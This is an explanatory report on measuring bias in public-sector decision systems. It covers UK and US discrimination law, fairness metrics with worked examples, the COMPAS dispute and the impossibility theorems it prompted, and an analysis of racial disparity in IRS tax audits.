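# Testing public-service AI for bias: methods, limits and audit rights after deployment

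## How bias in a public decision system is measured

Bias testing means checking whether a computer system treats people differently, or works less well for them, depending on their race, sex, age, disability or another attribute that discrimination law protects. It matters especially when a public body uses the system, because the people affected usually cannot go elsewhere. A benefits office may use a statistical model to estimate the chance that each new claim is incorrect. Tax authorities sort returns in a similar way, police forces compare faces caught on camera with a list of wanted people, and social workers have begun to read machine-written summaries of the records they use to decide a person's care. Testers use statistical measures to find differences in how such systems treat people, and discrimination law determines which differences the public body has to justify.

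"Bias" can be a criticism, but the standards body ISO uses the word neutrally for any systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Mittelstadt (2024) points out in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* that no system that classifies cases can work without bias in this sense. A fraud model that treated all claims alike, for example, could not pick out the fraudulent ones. Testers therefore look for differences that follow a protected characteristic (a personal attribute on which the law forbids discrimination) and then ask whether the public body can defend them.

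### What the systems do

A scoring system gives each case a number, often an estimated probability. A flagging system sends a case to an investigator when its score is above a chosen threshold. Matching systems, mainly face recognition, compute how similar two images are and report a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Summarising systems are language models that condense long notes. They produce neither a score nor a flag, so a tester has to compare the wording they produce for different people.

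Different tasks can produce different kinds of unfairness. ISO's list of unfair impacts, which Mittelstadt reproduces, includes unfair allocation, where a system withholds a resource or opportunity from some people; unfair quality of service, where it performs worse for some people; and stereotyping. A fraud flag raises the problem of allocation, and a face matcher that errs more often on some faces raises the problem of quality of service. A summary may raise all three problems.

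Much of the bias in a system starts in its data. The US state of Virginia's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, a manual for its agencies, gives the example of developers who use arrest records to measure crime and so over-represent the places that police patrol most. Other problems arise only in use. The cases a system processes may differ from those used to build or test it, which is called distribution shift, and a test before launch cannot detect a shift that has not happened yet. Virginia therefore requires its agencies to test before deployment, after every retraining and again in production, with a yearly test for high-risk systems. Staff behaviour can also alter the result. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns against "automation bias", in which officials assume that the system is right and stop reviewing its output properly.

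### Discrimination and the equality duty in British law

In Britain, the *Equality Act 2010* protects nine characteristics. Testers most often examine race, sex, age and disability; the others are sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Some of the Act's definitions affect how a tester should divide the data. An age group can be any range of ages, so testers can choose the bands, and a careless choice can hide a disparity by averaging it out. Race covers colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Two people share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability, so a single column marked "disabled" may combine people for whom a system works well with people for whom it works badly.

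Direct discrimination, under section 13, occurs when a body treats someone less favourably than others because of a protected characteristic. A model that took race as an input and raised the score of one racial group would be a clear example. For most characteristics, the body cannot defend such treatment by showing that it had a good purpose. The exception is age, where the body may defend the treatment by showing that it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

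Under section 19, a rule or practice that a body applies to everyone is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, it puts the complainant at that disadvantage too, and the body cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Most bias tests produce evidence of the disadvantage but much less evidence about proportionality, which depends on the system's purpose and the alternatives to it. Disabled people are also protected from unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from their disability, unless the body can justify the treatment or could not reasonably have known of the disability. A claimant can prove this kind of discrimination without comparing group rates.

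Section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010* also places an equality duty on public authorities. Whatever work it does, an authority must give "due regard" to three aims: ending unlawful discrimination, victimisation and harassment; making opportunities more equal for people with a protected characteristic; and encouraging good relations between them and everyone else. A private company has the same duty when it exercises public functions.

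The public sector equality duty concerns how an authority reaches its decisions. An authority can breach it by buying a flagging system without considering its effect on different groups, even if a later test finds no disparity. Nor does a disparity alone prove a breach. *Public sector equality duty under the Equality Act 2010*, by the housing charity Shelter, warns that a failure to comply "may not be fatal" to what the authority did. Police use of face recognition raises the question of what the courts expect an authority to find out about a system.

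### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a concept close to indirect discrimination, called disparate impact. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that employment practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote the doctrine into statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Virginia sets out the usual test in three parts: a protected group has significantly worse outcomes, no legitimate necessity justifies the practice that causes them, and an alternative would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

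The current legal status of disparate impact depends on which part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies. Title VII covers employment, and its text includes disparate impact. Title VI covers race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many state and local agencies that run benefits, health or policing systems. The Supreme Court reads Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination. The effects test came from regulations that federal departments had written under Title VI. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private people could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the departments alone.

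Federal departments have been dropping the disparate-impact standard. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told every agency to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules and, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, asked the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. The Department of Justice removed the standard from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation did the same on 11 June 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in July 2026, as did the Department of Labor, according to HR Dive, and the Education Department, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The HHS change probably matters most for the systems discussed here, because HHS grants support Medicaid and much of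 the states' child welfare work.

The Department of Justice gives a constitutional reason as well as a statutory one. It argues that a grant recipient that fears liability for unequal outcomes must first pay for an impact analysis, and then comes under pressure to take race into account to even out the outcomes, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. In June 2026 the department made a similar argument about employment in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*. But Title VII, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under it, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses.

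The statistics are also useful without the doctrine. Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups is a method, not a legal theory, according to a 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, and a large gap that an employer cannot explain can serve as circumstantial evidence of intentional discrimination. If courts reason the same way about publicly funded programmes, an agency that finds a disparity and does not investigate the cause still runs a legal risk.

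### Counting right and wrong flags

Nearly all the measures can be calculated from one small table. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that may be wrong, and has two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B. In group A, 100 claims are wrong, and the model flags 150 claims, 60 of them correctly. In group B, 200 claims are wrong, and the model flags 250, 120 of them correctly. The other numbers in the table can be found by subtraction.

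| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 60 true positives | 90 false positives | 150 |
| Group A, not flagged | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives | 850 |
| Group B, flagged | 120 true positives | 130 false positives | 250 |
| Group B, not flagged | 80 false negatives | 670 true negatives | 750 |

"Positive" here means that the model raised a flag, which is unfavorable to the applicant. In lending or hiring, it often means a favorable outcome, such as an approval or a job offer. A false positive then benefits the applicant, so anyone reading a test report should first check which outcome its writers counted as positive.

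The measures come from dividing the cells by different totals. The last column shows the relative likelihood, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group whose claims are wrong | wrong claims ÷ whole group | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Selection rate: share of the group that the model flags | flags ÷ whole group | 15% | 25% | 1.67 |
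| Hit rate: share of flags that prove correct | true positives ÷ flags | 40% | 48% | 1.20 |
| Miss rate: share of wrong claims that the model overlooks | false negatives ÷ wrong claims | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| False positive rate: share of people with correct claims who get a flag | false positives ÷ correct claims | 10% | 16.25% | 1.63 |
| False positive share: share of the whole group that gets a mistaken flag | false positives ÷ whole group | 9% | 13% | 1.44 |

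The model's miss rate is the same for both groups. Flagged files from group B are slightly more likely to contain an error, so on the hit rate the model is, if anything, harder on group A. Yet an honest claimant in group B is over 60 per cent more likely to be investigated than an honest claimant in group A. These results all come from the same model on the same day, and much of the divergence between them comes from the groups' base rates, which differ by a factor of two. The dispute over the American COMPAS risk score led to a proof that such conflicts are in general unavoidable.

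Choosing between measures therefore partly means choosing whose position counts. Virginia advises agencies to pick the definition of fairness that suits the use and to record why. For fraud detection, it suggests comparing false flags across groups, reasoning that a system should not falsely accuse one group more than another. Researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal hit rates "predictive parity".

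The hit rate groups together everyone above the threshold, however far above it they are. Calibration is a finer check because it compares people with the same score. A score is calibrated across groups if it means the same probability in each. Of the people in group A to whom the model gives a 30 per cent chance of a wrong claim, about 30 per cent should have one, and the same should hold in group B. Calibration is a property of the score itself, so moving the threshold does not affect it, but does change every measure in the table except the base rate. With a higher threshold, fewer people are flagged, there are fewer false positives, and more wrong claims go undetected.

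In face recognition, the true positive identification rate is how often the system correctly identifies a person who is on the watchlist. The false positive identification rate is how often it wrongly matches a person who is not on the watchlist to someone who is. Almost no one who walks past a police camera is on the watchlist, so even a very low false positive rate can matter. At a rate of one in a thousand, a crowd of 10,000 would produce about ten mistaken matches. If the rate is higher for one ethnic group, that group will make up a larger share of the mistaken matches than of the crowd.

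The worked example assumes, unrealistically, that someone knows the truth about all 2,000 claims. A real benefits office learns the truth only about the claims it investigates, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If officials check every flagged claim, they can calculate the selection rate, the hit rate and the false positive share, since none of these depends on whether the unflagged claims contain errors. The false positive share is the selection rate multiplied by the share of flags that turn out wrong. In group B, this is 25 per cent times 52 per cent, or 13 per cent. The office can estimate the base rate, the miss rate and the false positive rate only if it also investigates a random sample of unflagged claims. The investigations must also be reliable. If staff search one group's files harder, they will find more errors there, and the model will look more accurate for that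 group than it is.

### Chance, sample size and the four-fifths rule

A ratio from a test is an estimate, and another batch of applicants would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval expresses how different. For a ratio of two selection rates the usual method works on logarithms. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio, then calculate its standard error as

√(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m),

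where a and b are the numbers flagged in the two groups and n and m are the sizes of the groups. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a 95 per cent interval. If testers drew samples over and over and built an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

In the example, the selection ratio is 1.67 and the standard error is about 0.093, which gives an interval from 1.39 to 2.00, well above parity (a ratio of 1). The ratio of hit rates is 1.20, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.52, so the apparent advantage in accuracy for group B may be due to chance. This second ratio is less precise because hit rates use only the 400 flagged claims, while selection rates use all 2,000.

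Testers call a gap statistically significant when the interval excludes 1, or, in the related language of p-values, when a gap at least this large would be rare if the true rates were equal. The conventional cut-off for "rare" is 5 per cent. Significance depends on sample size as much as on the size of the gap. Keep the flagging rates of 15 and 25 per cent but test only 100 people from each group, and the interval widens to between 0.94 and 2.97: a serious disparity no longer counts as significant. Now suppose a tax authority tests a million people in each group and finds rates of 15.0 and 15.2 per cent. The ratio is 1.013, with an interval from 1.007 to 1.020. That is significant beyond any doubt, though few people would call it a serious inequality. (It still amounts to 2,000 extra flags, which a public body might want to understand.)

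Virginia recommends testing at least 100 people per group, but the small-sample calculation suggests that this is too few to reliably detect a gap that most people would find troubling. Its guidebook proposes, as a minimum standard, that error rates show no statistically significant difference between groups. On its own, that standard is easier for an agency to meet if it tests fewer people, because small tests rarely find significant differences. Reporting an interval for the gap is safer, because a wide interval shows how little the test could rule out.

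Many testers judge the size of a gap by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a relative likelihood below 0.80 or above 1.25 as large enough to matter. The rule comes from federal hiring guidelines, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. The upper limit is the lower one with the groups swapped, since 1 divided by 0.80 is 1.25. Virginia describes the rule as a screening tool and "not a safe harbor", so a ratio of 0.85 or 0.75 does not by itself determine whether a practice is lawful. The hiring guidelines may soon be rescinded. A proposal to do so went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

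By this rule, the model in the example passes on the hit rate and the miss rate but fails on the selection rate, the false positive rate and the false positive share. The rule should be used together with the interval. For the false positive share, the ratio of 1.44 is over the limit of 1.25, but the interval runs from 1.12 to 1.86, so the true ratio might be above or below the limit.

The result under the rule also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Group B's flagging rate is 1.67 times group A's, which clearly fails. But the model leaves alone 75 per cent of group B and 85 per cent of group A, a ratio of 0.88, which passes comfortably. The contrast is greater when flags are rarer. If a system flags 1 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of another, it flags the second group three times as often, yet the ratio of people left alone is 0.98. When the flag is a burden, the ratio of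 flagging rates is more informative. The difference in percentage points is also useful. Virginia gives 5 points between groups as an illustrative limit for error rates, and the false positive rates in the example are 6.25 points apart.

### Testing combinations of characteristics

A system can pass separate bias tests for race and sex and still be biased against Black women.

| | Applicants | Flagged | Selection rate |
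|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black men | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| White women | 900 | 135 | 15% |
| White men | 900 | 162 | 18% |

The selection rate is 16.5 per cent for Black applicants (33 out of 200), white applicants (297 out of 1,800), and women and men (165 out of 1,000 each). The usual tests for race and sex therefore both show exact parity, even though the system flags Black women at almost twice the average rate. In the test for race, the low rate for Black men cancels the high rate for Black women. The test for sex obscures that high rate by grouping Black women with a much larger number of white women.

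The remedy is to calculate each measure for combined groups, which researchers call intersectional groups. But each added characteristic divides the sample again. In Virginia's example table for this kind of analysis, the subgroups contain 45, 67 and 52 people, all below the state's recommended minimum of 100. Pooling several years of cases helps, as does testing the system in live use, where there are more cases. A tester who examines dozens of subgroups should also expect a few to look unusual by chance, and should check those again on new cases before drawing conclusions.

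British law only partly addresses intersectional discrimination. Section 14 of the *Equality Act 2010* would let a person claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, but it was still not in force in April 2026. The equality duty still does not stop an authority from examining combinations. The ICO lists intersectional discrimination among the known limits of technical fairness methods and expects organisations to analyse it.

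### Why deleting race or sex from the inputs is not enough

People concerned about bias often start by removing the protected characteristic from the model's inputs. This removes the most obvious form of direct discrimination, but other inputs, called proxies, may still carry much of the same information. Mittelstadt describes a system that screens job applications and has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance. It can put applicants who took maternity leave at a disadvantage even without data on sex or parenthood. Virginia's example is the zip code, which correlates closely with race in much of the United States.

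A model that never sees anyone's group can still flag one group more often than another. If 80 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A live in one district, and the model flags 30 per cent of claims from that district and 10 per cent from everywhere else, it will flag 26 per cent of group B and 14 per cent of group A, a relative likelihood of 1.86. Removing the district from the data might help, but the model may infer it from rent levels, the choice of school or the local office that handled the claim. The district may also help predict real errors, in which case removing it makes the model less accurate, perhaps for both groups. Since 2024, a British claimant from group A who lives in that district may also have a case, because section 19A of the *Equality Act 2010* extends protection from indirect discrimination to people outside the protected group who suffer substantively the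 same disadvantage.

Finding a proxy for a protected characteristic requires data on that characteristic, which the developers deleted. Calculating a selection rate for Black applicants also requires knowing, or at least estimating, which applicants are Black. The practical solution is to keep the characteristic out of the model and store it in a separate, secured file, which testers join to the decisions after the model has made them. Regulators generally accept this use. The ICO tells organisations to test protected characteristics thoroughly, and even to include them in the model where necessary to prevent discrimination, provided they document the risks. The EU's AI Act specifically permits the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, as Mittelstadt notes.

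Many public bodies never collected the data. Virginia suggests that such agencies consider starting to collect it, or cautiously infer the characteristic from surnames and addresses, as researchers did to test American tax audits for racial disparity. An outside tester may also need to obtain the characteristics, the decisions and the model itself from the public body or its supplier. The practical and legal ability to obtain them is called audit access, and without it a tester cannot begin to fill in the table of flags.

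## The COMPAS risk score: why fairness measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Both findings were correct, and researchers trying to explain this proved that several reasonable measures of fairness cannot, in general, all hold at once.

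### ProPublica's test in Broward County

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the data for its audit. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the Broward County sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters dropped scores from other stages, which left 11,757 people. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They then checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75 per cent of the matches.

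The reporters counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them again within two years, the period Northpointe's guide uses. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated any medium or high score as a flag, because the guide says supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The rates below come from ProPublica's counts of defendants with two years of records.

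| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Hit rate | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.91 times as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 1.72 to 2.12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The opposite mistake favoured white defendants. COMPAS gave a low score to nearly half of the white defendants who were later arrested again.

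When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. The ratio between them was larger than at the original threshold, which some critics thought too low. Longer criminal records do not explain the whole gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) compared defendants with no new arrest and adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge. The odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times without the adjustment.

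### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's main argument was that COMPAS has similar hit rates for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with a medium or high score, the chance of a new arrest is 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. The ratio is 1.06, with an interval from just under 1.00 to 1.14, so this small difference could be due to chance. Other researchers checked calibration, and Chouldechova confirms that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race.

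Northpointe also criticised how ProPublica had handled the data, for example by including people with less than two years of records in a regression. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that this type of regression accounts for the length of follow-up. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later made a stronger criticism. It found a mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year data set, which had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also distorts the hit rates, but it has little effect on the false positive and miss rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding.

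### The identity that links the measures

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, hit rate h and miss rate m. In that group, pN people will have a new arrest, and the score flags a share (1 − m) of them, which gives (1 − m)pN true positives. With a hit rate of h, there are (1 − h)/h false positives for every true one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives

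false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − h)/h] × (1 − m).

This holds for any yes-or-no flag, whether a computer or a person raises it. With the Broward figures it gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The first factor, the odds of a new arrest, is 1.63 times as large for Black defendants. If COMPAS had the same hit rate and the same miss rate for both groups, its false positive rate would therefore have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.91 because COMPAS misses a smaller share of the Black defendants who are arrested again. Its slightly higher hit rate for Black defendants offsets a little of this.

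The identity also shows how removing the disparity that ProPublica found would affect hit rates. If Black defendants had the same false positive and miss rates as white defendants, their hit rate would have to be 70 per cent, against 59 per cent for white defendants. The score would no longer have the property Northpointe was defending, and a judge who knew the hit rates would have reason to take a high score more seriously when the defendant was Black.

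### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags at a single threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Among people who will not reoffend, the average score is the same in both groups.
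- Among people who will reoffend, the average score is the same in both groups.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than school algebra. Treat the score as a probability. If it is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in the group who will reoffend, because ten people with a score of 0.3 include, on average, three who will. The average score in the group is therefore its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people who will not reoffend and y the average score of people who will. Then

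(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the Broward base rates, x would have to equal both 1.06 × (1 − y) and 0.65 × (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means that everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears, although a score can still fail the three conditions. Giving everyone the base rate as their score would then satisfy all three, but it would not help a judge distinguish between defendants.

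Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend any of the fairness conditions over the others. Their result applies no matter how the scores are produced, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates of risk would not avoid the conflict between them.

Equal selection rates conflict with the other measures too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) compares three properties of a score: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score has any two of them unless it predicts perfectly. The paper also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair. As long as the groups' data differ in some way, someone can construct another criterion that the system fails. This result matters less in practice than it may seem, because the extra criterion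 may not measure anything a claimant or a court would care about. It is still a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness that doesn't specify the criteria used.

### How much room the theorem leaves

The theorem allows one fairness measure to improve without another getting worse, although people often assume otherwise. In the benefits example, suppose better data let the office clear most of the honest claimants it had flagged, leaving 15 false positives in group A and 20 in group B. The miss rates stay at 40 per cent, while the hit rates rise to 80 and 86 per cent and the false positive rates fall to 1.7 and 2.5 per cent. The gaps between the groups in hit rate and false positive rate are now both smaller, whether the office measures them in percentage points or as ratios.

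Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a general version of this point. They take scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They then add up the calibration gap between the groups and the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, with weights for how many people each gap affects. The sum always equals

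(mean squared error of the score) × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

By ProPublica's counts, Black defendants make up 66.3 per cent of defendants who were arrested again and 54.7 per cent of those who were not, so the second factor is 0.116. Developers can't change this number by adjusting the score, but they can reduce the first factor by making the score more accurate. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that reduces accuracy increases total unfairness.

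Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. Models with more inputs were more accurate and had less total unfairness. Standard correction methods tended to shrink one gap, widen another and raise the total. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be small even when two gaps are large. Total unfairness is also less closely linked to accuracy when the outcome is an amount, such as the tax someone owes, rather than a yes or no.

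A public body may also accept small gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of false positive rate, miss rate and hit rate are arithmetically possible if each rate may differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. In Broward, for example, base rates differed by 12 points. If white defendants' rates stayed as they are, Black defendants could have a false positive rate of 28.3 per cent, a miss rate of 52.5 per cent and a hit rate of 64 per cent, and every gap would be under five points. But the miss rate for Black defendants would nearly double, from 28 per cent, which a county that uses the score to prevent crime might not accept. The arithmetic also does not guarantee that any threshold on the real COMPAS score would produce these rates.

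The same caution applies to Bell and colleagues' tests on five real data sets. For each task, they asked whether some selection of people would nearly equalise all three measures without lowering the hit rate. In a Ukrainian school mathematics test, where the base rates for rural and urban pupils were 40 and 28 per cent, such selections existed at almost any size. In the German test, with base rates of 27 and 9 per cent, there were none. However, the search used the true outcomes, which no agency has when it makes its decisions. Even where a fair selection exists, an agency would still need a model that could identify it. Low base rates also allow fewer such selections: there are fewer at 10 and 20 per cent than at 40 and 50 per cent. This is a problem for fraud detection, where base rates are low because most claims are correct.

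Developers have methods that aim for several measures at once. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted a model's output to make selection rates, error rates and hit rates more equal across groups, with little loss of performance. Some measures also conflict more than others. In the advertising simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), forcing equal selection rates badly disrupted the hit rates, while equalising the hit rates had little effect on the other measures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a tester who reports only one measure can't see these effects.

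### Who bears the harm of an error

One way to choose a measure is to ask who is harmed when the system is wrong. Chouldechova imagines a sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the Broward rates and a 12-month difference between those penalties, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. The hit rate does not measure this harm because it describes only the people the system flagged.

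If a flag brings help, the reasoning reverses. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. Pupils the model overlooks lose out, so the school should look first at the miss rate. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice when it tested a model for checking welfare applications.

### One threshold for everyone

Others argue that equal error rates are the wrong goal. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) compares the benefit of detaining someone with its cost. In its model, detention prevents a violent crime with probability r and has a cost c, measured in crimes prevented. Detention is worthwhile exactly when r is greater than c, whatever the person's race, so the best policy applies a single threshold to everyone. Equalising selection rates or false positive rates generally requires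 different thresholds for different groups, which prevents less crime for the same cost.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates are a poor sign of discrimination because they depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose everyone has either a 10 or a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, the score measures that risk exactly, and the system flags anyone above 50 per cent. In one group 20 people out of 100 have the higher risk, and in the other 50 do. In both groups, 60 per cent of those flagged reoffend. The false positive rate is 10 per cent in the first group and 31 per cent in the second, even though the system treats people with the same risk identically. To equalise these rates, the system would have to flag low-risk people in the first group or ignore high-risk people in the second.

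This argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are good and wrongful detention harms everyone equally, but neither condition is certain. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that calibration is a weak safeguard. A bank that judged applicants only by neighbourhood could have calibrated scores and still refuse loans to creditworthy people from minorities. Treating people with the same risk alike may also require the model to use a protected characteristic, such as sex. ProPublica found that, among people COMPAS rated high-risk, 61.2 per cent of men reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward did not use. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a single threshold may be wrong where decisions have wider effects, as in lending or education.

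### Different thresholds for different groups

The direct way to equalise error rates is to set a separate threshold for each group. A court might, for example, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be best to let hit rates differ so that error rates can match, and gives separate thresholds as one way to do this. If hit rates were kept equal, the miss rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70 per cent to bring their false positive rate down to that of white defendants.

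The objection to racial thresholds, both in principle and in law, is that they would treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. In the United States, courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as presumptively suspect and examine them with heightened scrutiny. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel could cite university admissions as a case where race-conscious decisions were allowed. The Supreme Court struck down such admissions in 2023, so a public body would now find racial thresholds harder to defend. In Britain, a lower threshold for one racial group would probably be direct discrimination, whatever its purpose. A public body in either country faces less legal risk if it improves the model's data or moves the threshold for everyone.

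### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these calculations use arrests in place of crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solve only a minority of crimes, citing FBI figures of 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, arrest data will overstate the difference in reoffending. Suppose that 60 per cent of each group in Broward reoffended, and that police caught 86 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 66 per cent of the white ones. That would produce the observed base rates of about 51 and 39 per cent with no difference in behaviour. The hit rates and error rates would be wrong too, since some of the "false positives" would be people who reoffended but were not caught.

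Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by uneven policing. But ProPublica's figures for violent crime show a similar disparity, with false positive rates of 38 per cent for Black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants. Only 21 per cent of the Black defendants flagged and 17 per cent of the white defendants flagged had a new arrest for violence.

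Adjusting the data to equalise the base rates does not solve the problem either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues did this by resampling. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

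## US tax audits: testing for racial disparity without race data

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, and its software for choosing which tax returns to audit does not use race as an input. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated race from names and addresses and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers' 2014 returns at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for other taxpayers. The paper traced much of the disparity to a decision about which kind of error the audits should look for.

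Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), which tops up the wages of low and middle earners. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year, and by official estimates about a quarter of the payments are improper. The amount depends on income and the number of children, and a child must generally live with the claimant for more than half the year. A program called the Dependent Database uses rules and risk scores to select about three-quarters of the claimants the IRS audits, without an official reviewing its selections. The IRS conducts nearly all the audits by mail. In two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit ends, and a claimant who does not reply usually loses the credit.

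### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

To estimate the probability that a taxpayer is Black, the researchers started from the share of Americans who are Black, 12.2 per cent, and updated it using the taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They used mortgage applications to measure how common each first name is in each racial group, and census data for surnames and neighbourhoods.

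The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 0.122/0.878, or 0.139. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of information multiplies the odds by how many times as common it is among Black people as among others. The figures below are invented.

| Information added | Times as common among Black people | Odds | Probability that the taxpayer is Black |
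|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.139 | 12% |
| First name | 4 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Surname | 3 | 1.67 | 63% |
| Neighbourhood | 2.5 | 4.17 | 81% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. The researchers accept that this is probably false, so they repeated the analysis with neighbourhood alone, which does not need the assumption, and still found a large disparity.

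Only 4.4 per cent of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of 90 per cent or more, so few could be identified as Black with near certainty. Labelling everyone above 50 per cent as Black would have missed about a third of Black taxpayers, and about a third of the people labelled would not have been Black. The researchers therefore used the probabilities themselves.

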